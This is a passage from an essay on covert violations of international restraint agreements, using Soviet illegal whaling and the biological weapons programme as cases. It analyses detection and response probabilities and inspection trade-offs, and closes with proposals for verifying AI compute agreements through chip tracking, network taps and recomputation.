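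The committee ignored most of the Soviet data and based its estimates on other countries' data. Alexei Solyanik, the whaling captain, had told Holt at an IWC meeting that the committee "should not waste too much time" on the Soviet numbers. Leaving out unreliable data made statistical sense, and the committee's work led to the large cuts in the catch limit from 1963. But the IWC did not ask why the Soviet data were so bad.

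The collapse of the humpbacks was the most dramatic sign of cheating. In 1963 the IWC "took note" of the committee's finding that deaths had risen very sharply among the humpbacks that fed south of Australia and New Zealand. In 1965 Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian biologist and the leading authority on these whales, published his own calculations, which showed that the reported catches were too small to account for the death rate. He considered other explanations and concluded that somebody was killing large numbers of humpbacks illegally.

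Chittleborough drew attention to two metal tags, though he did not name a country. Scientists marked whales by firing numbered steel cylinders into them with a shotgun, and whalers sent back any cylinders they found while cutting up a carcass. Clapham and Ivashchenko explain that in 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding tag 15898 in a sperm whale and tag 21815 in a fin whale. According to the IWC's records, scientists had fired both tags into humpbacks.

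The IWC did not investigate, even though thousands of humpbacks were missing and tags indicated that Soviet whalers had apparently killed two humpbacks and reported them as other species. Some people assumed that a clerk had copied the numbers wrongly, which would have been a fair guess if the tags had been the only evidence.

The commission's members were also willing to discuss cheating as long as nobody named the cheaters. In 1964 the IWC's Scientific Committee complained that whalers were reporting an unnatural number of sperm whales at or just above the minimum length. The following year the IWC acknowledged "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the length rule on a large scale, but it did not name the countries or describe the evidence.

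### Why nobody accused Moscow

Norway's whalers made their charges at home, but its delegates did not repeat them at the IWC because they feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw from its agreements if accused of blatant violations. Their fear was reasonable, because Norway and the Netherlands had themselves recently withdrawn. The remaining members could not agree on a common limit, so each country set its own, and the total catch in 1959–60 was 15,512 units, about a thousand above the previous limit.

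Delegates who thought the Soviet fleets were taking a few hundred extra whales could sensibly tolerate it to keep a large whaling nation in the convention. They might have acted differently if they had known that the true Soviet catch was far above its share. In hindsight, the fear that the Soviet Union would leave looks misplaced, because it was already hunting as it pleased, and if it had left, the other countries would at least have known about it.

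The convention also gave them no procedure for reporting another country's infractions, and whaling countries strongly resisted creating one. Each government had to report only its own infractions.

This was an obstacle, though a determined government could get around it. In the mid-1950s the Japanese delegation gave the IWC documents proving that the *Olympic Challenger*, a factory ship belonging to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, was killing whales in prohibited places and seasons. The ship sailed under Panama's flag for a Uruguayan company and operated outside the IWC. Japan risked very little by accusing Onassis, since he had no vote at the IWC and no share of the catch to negotiate.

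Some of the Soviet Union's rivals were also breaking the rules. Norwegian whalers suspected the Japanese of taking undersized whales, and later research showed they were right. After the Soviet catches became public, the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov told Holt that Japanese colleagues had privately admitted their fleets falsified catches on a large scale, and that Soviet officials had known about it. This account is second-hand, but if it is true, Japan could not have exposed the Soviet Union without risking exposure itself.

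Norwegian whalers also left up to a quarter of their minke catch out of the statistics in the 1980s, according to Holt's foreword to *Commercial Whaling* (1994), a briefing from the animal welfare campaign group IFAW. But this happened much too late to explain Norway's silence in 1960.

The silence of Australia and New Zealand is harder to explain. Their humpback stations had closed for lack of whales, so they had less to lose from a quarrel, and Chittleborough had given them an argument. They may have doubted that two tags and a calculation would persuade anyone. Moscow could have called the tags a clerical error and disputed the calculation, and no neutral observer had been on the ships to contradict Moscow.

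### The long argument over observers

In 1954 (1955 according to Ivashchenko and colleagues), Norway proposed putting foreign observers on every factory ship to watch the work and check the species, sex and length of each whale. For procedural reasons the IWC did not put the proposal on its agenda until 1957, and the scheme did not start until 1972.

The Soviet Union gave a series of reasons for delaying Norway's proposal for observers. From 1959 it refused to join meetings on the subject, arguing that observers would be useless while some Antarctic whaling countries were outside the convention. Norway itself had left the convention, which gave Moscow an excuse to avoid the proposal.

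Moscow next wanted to wait for the agreement on national shares, which took years because the five countries argued over tiny amounts. The others once offered the Netherlands a bonus of 80 units, and the Dutch held out for 90. The Dutch fleet eventually got a share of about 900 units and caught only 457 of them in 1962–63. After the five governments signed the agreement in June 1962, Soviet delegates said that talks on observers would be pointless until all five had ratified it. Ratification took another year. Meanwhile, Ishkov, the fisheries minister and Soviet commissioner at the IWC, had demanded that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries.

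In 1963 the IWC agreed on draft rules that would give observers immediate access to all records and let them watch every part of the operation. The Soviet Union then said it could not accept the scheme until the other countries renegotiated the catch shares they had just agreed on. Japan, which had spent a lot of money buying foreign fleets for their shares, refused to discuss renegotiating them until everyone had accepted the observer rules and a catch limit. In 1965 the Soviet delegation said the scheme must also cover land stations that caught Antarctic whales. The agreement expired after the 1965–66 season, before any observer had gone to sea.

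Talks on a new scheme began in 1966. The Soviet Union wanted one set of rules for ships and land stations, while the other delegations wanted to deal with them separately. Amending the IWC's rules was also slow, and members did not accept the scheme until 1971.

Most of these Soviet arguments seemed reasonable. It would have been unfair to inspect some countries' fleets and not others', or to watch ships while ignoring shore stations. Other governments also had their own reasons to delay, so the Soviet Union did not stand out as the one country afraid of inspection. But it usually raised a new objection once the others had met the old one, and anyone could have used that pattern to judge its sincerity.

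Soviet scientists were franker in secret. The fleet report that put illegal whales at 60 per cent of the Antarctic kill in the 1961–62 season was trying to estimate how much the fleets would lose if observers were introduced. The report, which Alfred Berzin co-wrote, described international control as a "real possibility" in the very near future. It predicted that under such control all the illegal whales, including every humpback, would disappear from the catch, and the fleets would have to live mainly on sei and sperm whales, with some fin and blue whales.

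Observers arrived after a delay of about ten years, which was worth a great deal to the whaling industry. In the 1964–65 season alone, Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 1,018 blue whales, 4,489 humpbacks and 350 right whales, all protected by then. In the last four seasons before observers arrived, the fleets took almost 9,800 units against a quota of less than 1,000 a season.

### Did the observers work?

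The best figures on what changed in 1972 concern Japanese whaling. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compares two sets of sperm whale lengths from the Southern Hemisphere. The Soviet set comes from the forms Tormosov kept, which give the true lengths for the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* fleet from 1960 to 1975. The Japanese set is what Japan officially reported to the IWC.

Few female sperm whales reach the old minimum length of 38 feet (11.6 metres). Clapham and Ivashchenko reasoned that if Japanese crews had been exaggerating lengths, the share of very long females in their reports should fall once foreign observers came aboard.

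| Female sperm whales | Number, 1960–71 | 11.6 m or longer | Number, 1972 onwards | 11.6 m or longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, as reported | 5,799 | 98.1% | 1,665 | 9.1% |
| *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, true record | 5,536 | 2.8% | 4,153 | 4.1% |

The Japanese figures from before 1972 are not believable. Nearly nine in ten of the females were recorded as between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. To catch so many whales just above the limit and almost none below it, harpooners would have had to judge the length of swimming animals almost perfectly. They would also have had to find large females that the Soviet fleet could not find.

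The two countries hunted females in the same latitudes, so geography does not explain the difference. Soviet crews were not avoiding large females either, since heavier whales counted for more towards their production targets. Japan's figures for males were nearly as suspicious. Japan reported that 99.6 per cent of the males it caught were of legal length, compared with 75.3 per cent in the true Soviet record.

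The fall from 98.1 to 9.1 per cent supports the charge of falsification, but it is weaker evidence that observers stopped it. The IWC's lower minimum length of 9.2 metres also dates from 1972, so a Japanese crew that killed a ten-metre female could now report her true length without admitting an offence, whether or not an observer was watching. Clapham and Ivashchenko mention the new limit but do not separate its effect from that of the observers.

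The Japanese lengths reported after 1972 follow an ordinary bell-shaped curve, much like the Soviet lengths. If crews had kept overstating lengths to meet the new 9.2-metre minimum, the reported lengths should have clustered just above it. So Japan had probably stopped falsifying lengths on a large scale, but it also had much less reason to falsify them.

Clapham and Ivashchenko suggest that large females became slightly more common in the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*'s catch because observers prevented it from killing many whales shorter than 9.2 metres. Even if observers had this effect, females as a group did not benefit. The fleet killed about 460 females a year before 1972 and more than 1,000 a year from 1972 to 1975, when many more females were legal to kill.

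The same two scientists had already used Soviet records to check Japanese catches in the North Pacific. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compared fleets hunting in the same place at the same time. For part of August 1969, Japan claimed to have killed 30 times as many legal-sized females as a Soviet fleet in the same area, according to PBS's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s*. This comparison is stricter than the southern one because both fleets had the same whales to choose from.

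Japanese insiders exposed other falsification at their country's coastal stations. In *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics* (1999), the scientist T. Kasuya questioned the numbers, lengths and sexes that the stations had reported for sperm whales. He and a former station manager, I. Kondo, later showed that one coastal company had also falsified its reports of Bryde's whale catches. Misreporting at Japanese stations continued until at least 1987, fifteen years after the observer scheme began.

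Japanese catcher boats sometimes killed several whales and delivered only the largest to the factory ship, because bigger whales earned bigger bonuses. One estimate is that each fleet left several hundred whales out of its reports this way. The total could be in the thousands, though there is no evidence that Japan's hidden catch ever matched the Soviet Union's.

An obvious weakness of the observer scheme was that the Soviet Union and Japan supplied each other's observers. The men on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Even an honest observer had a hard job, because he was responsible for a factory ship that worked around the clock, and the catcher boats could radio ahead when they were bringing in an illegal whale.

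Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how a Soviet crew in the North Pacific distracted one such observer in 1972. A crew member invited him to a party for his absent wife's birthday and gave him vodka while the others cut up a blue whale on deck, which took only about half an hour. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales illegally in the scheme's first year.

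Some observers seem to have known about the cheating. Crews would record three undersized whales as two larger ones, and the observer would ask for the "score", as in a football match. Mikhalev and two colleagues told the IWC in 2009 that the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* had similarly recorded three or four minke whales as two or three, with exaggerated lengths. Clapham warned the IWC's Scientific Committee that the Soviet data from after 1972, which everyone had considered reliable, apparently were not.

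Holt's description of this kind of international inspection as "never more than a bad joke" seems too harsh. The evidence of collusion comes mainly from former Soviet whalers and scientists, and the 2009 paper covers only one fleet, although it suggests the practice was common. More importantly, large-scale unrestricted whaling by Soviet fleets did stop in 1972. Tricks like the birthday party used to hide a blue whale could not have hidden 4,489 humpbacks in a season.

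Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because far fewer protected whales were left to kill by then. But the Soviet scientists who had secretly studied the question expected observers to make a large difference, and the Soviet government spent more than a decade trying to keep them off its ships. Even a tired observer who could be bribed or distracted probably limited the cheating to what the crew could hide from him.

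### How the truth came out

Many people in the Soviet whaling industry knew that the catch data was falsified, but the state made it very hard for them to reveal this. Some years after his meeting with Ishkov, Mikhalev took proof to a vice-minister named Ritov. Ritov promised an investigation, but the report blamed nobody, and Mikhalev's career was effectively over.

Berzin condemned the whaling in secret reports but never considered publishing them. He writes in his memoir that he had promised to keep the data secret and always acted lawfully. He also served as the whaling expert for a regional office that censored publications, where he did his best to prevent leaks.

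A public scandal in 1965 could have exposed the illegal catches but did not. The newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published a long article about Solyanik's brutal treatment of his crews, and he lost his command, but the article never mentioned illegal whaling. The scandal also effectively ruined the career of the article's author.

The Soviet Union stopped whaling in 1987 and dissolved four years later. In November 1993 Yablokov, who was by then President Yeltsin's adviser on ecology, told 1,500 marine mammal scientists at a conference in Galveston, Texas, that his country had run a huge illegal whaling campaign since 1948. He gave more details in a letter to the journal *Nature* in January 1994. The cheating took about 45 years to detect, three times as long as the biological weapons programme. By then it was too late for the other whaling countries to respond by changing their own catches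 or threatening to leave the commission, and they could only correct the record.

Even that depended on Tormosov and a few other biologists, who had taken considerable personal risks to keep the true data. Some of the men who had promoted the illegal whaling destroyed records to keep the new government from making them public.

Yablokov, Berzin, Mikhalev, Tormosov and Vyacheslav Zemsky corrected most of the Antarctic figures during the 1990s. The North Pacific figures took longer. A first attempt in 2000 left large gaps, which Yulia Ivashchenko later helped to fill after she found declassified fleet reports in Russian public archives. In 2009 Clapham and Ivashchenko thought the Soviet Union had probably hidden catches of more than 200,000 whales, but new evidence has since lowered the estimate to about 180,000.

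Japanese scientists questioned some of the corrected figures because they doubted that Soviet ships could have processed so many whales in the time available. Ivashchenko and colleagues reply that Japanese ships used far more of each carcass. A large Soviet factory ship could process 100 humpbacks in a day when its crew took only the blubber. The IWC has accepted the Soviet biologists' data as its official record.

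The corrected catch numbers matter for any future whaling because the IWC's scientists designed a method for setting catch limits that uses both past catches and an estimate of how many whales are left. Holt argued that the method would automatically give larger quotas to whalers who under-reported their catches. The Scientific Committee had tested the method in computer simulations and considered it safe even with large-scale cheating, at least over a hundred years.

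The disclosure did less to change how the IWC checks its members. In 2009, Science reported, the commission still relied on governments to report their own catches and could not enforce its rules. Holt wanted a watertight inspection system. Lars Walløe, a Norwegian whale scientist, thought whalers had less incentive to deceive now that they hunted for meat rather than oil.

Walløe's argument is hard to accept, since Japan's observers had ignored Soviet violations partly because of Japan's demand for whale meat. Genetic tests can check the meat itself, and surveys of markets in Japan and South Korea have repeatedly found products from illegally killed species. Norway and Japan both built DNA databases of legally caught whales to help identify such meat, but Ivashchenko and Clapham reported in 2014 that neither country would let outsiders check them.

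## When does secret cheating pay, and how likely is it to be caught?

A government that cares only about its own advantage will break a restraint agreement in secret when it expects to gain more than it loses. In symbols, it cheats when

G > d × r × C

Here G is the gain from cheating, d is the chance that the other parties detect it, r is the chance that they respond if they detect it, and C is the loss their response would cause the cheater. G and d must cover the same period, such as a year.

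Suppose a cheater gains 10 units from a year of cheating and would lose 100 if other parties responded. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and the chance of a response once cheating is detected is also 50 per cent, the expected loss is 25, which is more than the gain. If the chance of a response is only 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2.5. Even certain detection would then raise it only to 5, still less than the gain, so better satellites or more inspectors would not deter the cheater.

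In the whaling case, r was close to zero, since no government made a formal accusation despite about twenty years of warning signs.

The weapons programme is a less clear example. Until 1989 other governments had suspicions but no proof, so a low chance of detection may explain the cheating as much as a low chance of response does. But even after Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States complained only in private, and the later response included Western money to convert the laboratories. Soviet leaders could not have known in 1971 that the consequences of exposure would be so mild, and their extreme secrecy suggests that they expected some.

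Responding to cheating often has drawbacks for the honest side too. Norway feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the whaling agreements, and Western leaders wanted Gorbachev's help with German reunification. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that American governments usually try to protect negotiations by not calling out violations and by observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped.

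Exposure can lead to penalties, as it did for Iran. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's nuclear programme in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). International inspectors then found Iran in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in 2015. Unlike the Soviet Union, Iran had no veto in the Security Council.

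Monitoring can also work without punishment, by making cheating harder. A foreign observer on a factory ship made it more difficult to butcher humpbacks by the thousand, which reduced G. This may be why the Soviet government resisted observers so strongly even though nobody was punishing it.

People who design new agreements can easily neglect how to respond when cheating is detected. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is an overview of ways to verify and enforce agreements on AI. It lists among its limitations that it does not specify what should happen after detection, or what kind of response would deter violations.

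### How long a violation can last

If the chance of detection, d, is the same every year and independent of earlier years, a violation goes undetected for n years with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 5 per cent, that probability is 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49 for 14 years and 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21 for 30 years. On average, the cheater would collect the gain for 20 years before being caught.

| Yearly chance of detection | Survives 5 years | Survives 14 years | Survives 30 years |
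|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the yearly chance of detection from how long a secret lasted. A secret has an even chance of lasting 15 years, as the weapons programme did, if the yearly chance of detection is about 4.5 per cent. For the 45 years of hidden whaling, the figure is about 1.5 per cent. These estimates are rough, since each comes from one case and the yearly chance surely varied. The whaling fleets were probably easiest to catch around 1960, when they were growing fastest and the humpbacks were disappearing.

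The first column matters most for a temporary agreement. A cheater who needs only five years has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding detection for that long, even if the other side has a 10 per cent chance of catching it each year.

Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden AI system after its makers have trained and copied it gives the other side information but no warning. Yablokov's disclosures about Soviet whaling also came too late, six years after the whaling had stopped.

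An agreement may have several kinds of checks, but a sensible cheater will look for the weakest one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore estimates a system's overall chance of detection as roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 60 per cent of illegal work at civilian laboratories but only 5 per cent at military bases, a government will put the work on a base, and the overall chance of detection will be about 5 per cent. This estimate may be wrong if the least-watched route is slow or expensive, or if a cheater spreads small violations over several routes. But it fits the Russian case fairly well, because the British and American visitors got into Biopreparat's institutes but never the army's.

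### Could 30,000 people keep a secret?

People inside a secret programme can also expose it, and a large programme has many of them. Suppose 30,000 insiders each had the same small chance p of revealing the Soviet weapons programme in any year, independently of one another. Over 15 years that makes 450,000 person-years, and the chance that nobody talked is about e^(−450,000p). If the secret had an even chance of lasting that long, then

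p = 0.693 / 450,000 ≈ 1.5 in a million per person a year.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) made similar estimates from three American scandals. He wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which would have required a huge number of people to stay silent.

| Secret | People | Years | Leaks per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
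| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic failures | 500 | 6 | 245 |

His formula is slightly different and gives about 1.6 in a million for the Soviet figures, or 40 per cent of his lowest American rate. This difference is weak evidence that the KGB reduced leaks, because even at the American rate of 4.09 in a million, a secret with 30,000 insiders would have an 18 per cent chance of lasting 15 years. A single case also leaves the true rate very uncertain. Any rate from about 0.06 to 8 in a million gives at least a 1 in 40 chance of the secret lasting 15 years, and at least a 1 in 40 chance of it coming out within that time.

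The figure of 30,000 is also doubtful, because it is a low estimate of Biopreparat's staff, not a count of the people who knew about the weapons. If only 3,000 people knew, the leak rate would be ten times as high. The programme also took years to build up. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, revised his formula for cases in which the number of insiders changes, where the person-years have to be added up year by year. If the number grew steadily from nothing to 30,000, there were only 225,000 person-years, and the rate comes to about 3 in a million, which is close to the American figures.

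Grimes counted whole workforces to get the lowest plausible leak rate. Even at that rate, he calculates, a secret kept by more than 838 people has a greater than 5 per cent chance of being exposed within 15 years. Moscow relied on many more people than that, so by this standard it took a large risk.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that such calculations prove very little. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes concedes that this may make his rates too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset this. Hagen replies that a headcount is a poor guide to how many people know a secret. For the moon landing, Grimes used NASA's peak employment of 411,000, although most of those employees would not have been told about a hoax.

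Hagen's best objection is to Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 a technician at the American telephone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and very little happened. The programme became an acknowledged fact only in 2013, when Edward Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee experiment in 1972, had tried several times before anyone paid attention.

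In the cheating model's terms, Grimes counts every leak as a detection that others will act on. But governments listened to Pasechnik because he had run one of the institutes. The same story from a junior technician might only have been added to the suspicious information that British and American intelligence already had.

### What five quiet years prove

A government that is keeping an agreement and sees no sign of cheating has to decide how much that should reassure it.

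If 300 of 1,000 rivals cheat from the first day, and each cheat has a 10 per cent chance of being caught each year, then 59 per cent of the cheats (0.9⁵), or 177, will still be undetected after five years. The 700 honest rivals will also have clean records, so about 20 per cent of the 877 rivals with clean records will be cheating. Five years without detection therefore lower the probability that a rival is cheating only from 30 per cent to about 20.

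Years without a detection are stronger evidence of compliance when the checks are better. The same five years would reduce the suspicion to about 1 per cent if the yearly chance of detection were 50 per cent, but only to 29 per cent if it were 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the checks never accuse an honest party and that nobody starts cheating partway through. If a rival might have started last month, the earlier quiet years are weaker evidence that it is complying now.

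*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) recounts how American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. They had almost no direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes so well that they did not expect to find any. If the chance of detection is that low, a lack of evidence should do little to reduce suspicion. The agencies' mistake was to treat a suspicion that nobody could test as a finding. Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

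### Why governments refuse inspections that would reassure others

More intrusive inspections would have settled the question about Iraq. Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so rarely agree to such inspections, given that an arms race is expensive for both sides and leaves them in much the same position as an agreement would.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and another watches it. Under a deal, the first state promises not to arm and gets better terms in return. It will keep the promise if

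δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. Success is worth W − V, where W is the value of a conflict with the new weapons and V is the value of being punished after getting caught. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the value that the deal creates, which the other state can offer as a reward. It can withdraw the reward if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it detects a failed attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ makes future gains and losses count for less than present ones.

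Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 10, W − V is 40, k is 1 and δ is approximately 1. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the monitoring state needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If arming has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, the required chance of detection rises to about 63 per cent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

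Two of the model's assumptions make cheating look riskier than it was for the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state which succeeds in arming will reveal its weapons at once to get better terms from its rival. But Moscow kept its germ weapons secret even after it had them, and a whaling fleet has no reason to announce its extra oil. They also assume that detection brings punishment. If only one detected violation in five is punished, even perfect monitoring deters no better than a 20 per cent chance of detection with certain punishment, which is not enough to prevent cheating in the first example above.

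In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always agree on inspections thorough enough to deter cheating, however valuable the weapon. In practice, inspectors also learn military secrets, and the inspecting side might then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

A deal must give the monitoring state enough access to trust the promise, but not so much that the inspected state is no longer safe. If the monitoring state needs more access than the inspected state can safely give, no deal is possible, even if neither side wants an arms race.

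Saddam Hussein had good reason to obstruct weapons inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Iraq's presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

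Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between openness and safety. That is less certain than they suggest, because the US government had spent years trying to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade. But their explanation of his behaviour is convincing, because Iraq obstructed visits mainly at the sites where inspectors could learn most about how to target him.

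Honest governments refuse inspections too. Britain opposed them in the disarmament talks between the world wars because its military stocks were dangerously low. It had promised to help defend France, and ministers feared that the French would discover how little help it could give.

A better method of inspection can sometimes verify an agreement without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. A sensor at a missile factory's gate could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

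American officials had honest reasons not to want Soviet inspectors in their laboratories in 1971, so a refusal to open a laboratory was weak evidence that either country was cheating. A factory ship probably held far fewer secrets unrelated to whaling. The Soviet Union's long resistance to observers on its factory ships was therefore better evidence of cheating than its resistance to laboratory inspections or Iraq's resistance to palace inspections.

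No formula can settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

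### How dual use hides a violation

Some violations are hard for inspectors to spot even on site. Vaynman and Volpe look at four features that make military use easy or hard to tell from civilian use: what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions share a development process, how each side deploys it, and how fast an owner can convert it between uses.

Soviet germ weapons were hard to identify on all four counts, but long-range missiles became easier to tell from space rockets over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. The United States would not agree to freeze missile numbers without inspections of both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch sites.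 The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Vaynman attributes this success to better satellites in her paper with Coe, but to changes in the rockets themselves in her paper with Volpe. There is good evidence for the second explanation, since American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but could not distinguish the space programme from the military one. Better satellites would still have helped with counting missiles, so both changes probably mattered.

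Countries may accept inspection of a technology even when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, yet most countries let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because the nuclear industry is isolated, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other factories. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not mention a wider military risk. Biotechnology was similarly isolated until the 1950s. After the discoveries in molecular biology, it spread through medicine and industry, so inspectors looking for weapons would also see a great deal of valuable commercial work.

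Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult, because the military purpose of a system may be hidden in its code and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that governments might do better to restrict how others use AI than what they possess, although this means responding only after the harm. Daley is a little more hopeful about the training stage, because training a leading AI system takes thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and a large building, which are easier to find than a microbe. But the same building may also house commercial and intelligence work that its owners want to protect.

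### How typical are the Soviet cases?

Nobody can calculate what share of restraint agreements are secretly broken, because successful cheating is missing from the record. If the Soviet Union had survived, historians might still be using its false whaling figures.

The survival table gives a rough idea of how many violations could still be undetected. If the yearly chance of detection is 5 per cent, 79 per cent of the violations that began thirty years ago should have been detected by now. If it is 1.5 per cent, as the whaling case suggests, only about 36 per cent should have been. For agreements signed in the past decade, the record would be weak evidence of whether anyone had cheated.

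Iraq also hid its cheating successfully before 1991. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it concealed how far its nuclear programme had got and came very close to building a bomb. Outsiders learned the truth only after Iraq had lost a war and Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had defected. No treaty could have arranged either event, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the defection to a family dispute.

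Compliance is also under-recorded, but for a different reason: a laboratory that keeps the rules attracts little attention. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size and number of large warships. They had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Coe and Vaynman find that the treaties held down spending on such ships for more than a decade. Japan and Germany later abandoned the limits rather than pretend to comply indefinitely.

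The destruction of chemical weapons is a more recent example. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and its inspectors watch them destroy the stockpiles and factories they have declared. Any member can also request a short-notice inspection of another, which the other may not refuse. Wasil and colleagues discuss this alongside the case of Syria, which used chemical weapons while a member and failed to comply with inspections. The other members suspended some of Syria's rights, a fairly light penalty for so serious a breach. Inspectors can also verify only the destruction of what they know about, so a government that declares most of its stock and hides the rest will look much like one that has declared everything.

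We cannot estimate how often governments cheat from these examples, because there are too few of them and they are not a random sample of agreements. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments mostly sign arms agreements that they can check, so the average signed agreement should be safer than the average proposal. The BWC was an exception because governments signed it without any means of checking it, and until 1972 whaling governments inspected their own ships. The Soviet record is a poor guide to how often states cheat on well-monitored treaties. It is more relevant to agreements with no independent checks and a large reward for cheating, but we still cannot tell from two cases how many other governments had the same opportunity and kept their word.

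## Could a state hide an AI project from an agreement that limits computing power?

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in the newsletter thezvi, warns that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. It says that companies and countries are under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask for a slowdown.

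According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his researchers had helped shape the statement. He has also reportedly talked to the White House about building the tools. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and the request doesn't specify what inspectors would check. Still, it came from people whose own work inspectors would watch, whereas the Soviet Union kept observers off its factory ships for more than a decade. But employees can't commit their companies or the Chinese government to an agreement.

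The most detailed proposals start with computing power. Inspectors would monitor the production, distribution and use of AI chips, and some proposals would also have them watch AI researchers.

### Counting chips

Very few companies can make the chips that train advanced AI systems. Scientific advisers to the UN (2025) note that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* lists other bottlenecks. Three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore record nearly every new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a data centre. China has its own chip designers and factories, so inspectors would need access there too.

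Chips are easier to count than germ weapons or whales because no state can yet build a secret factory for the leading types. Chips also last for years, so inspectors can compare the number that factories have made with the number they find. Nobody could have made this comparison for germ weapons or whales. A laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a single vial, and breweries and vaccine makers use fermenters much like those in a weapons plant. Whales came from the open sea, and nobody knew exactly how many there were.

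After inspectors locate the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden system or to answer customers' questions. The crudest check is to switch the chips off and make sure they stay off. Engineers are working on checks that would let permitted work continue.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The taps would compute hashes of the data, which are short strings of digits that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal the data. An auditor could later pick some of the traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. The facility would confirm that the data match the hash and check whether the work was allowed, without showing the data to the auditor.

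Auditors could also use recomputation, in which they repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether they get the same result. The hardware engineering firm Amodo responded to the July statement with *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which describes a pilot that combines recomputation with network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks and publishes the results, including the failures.

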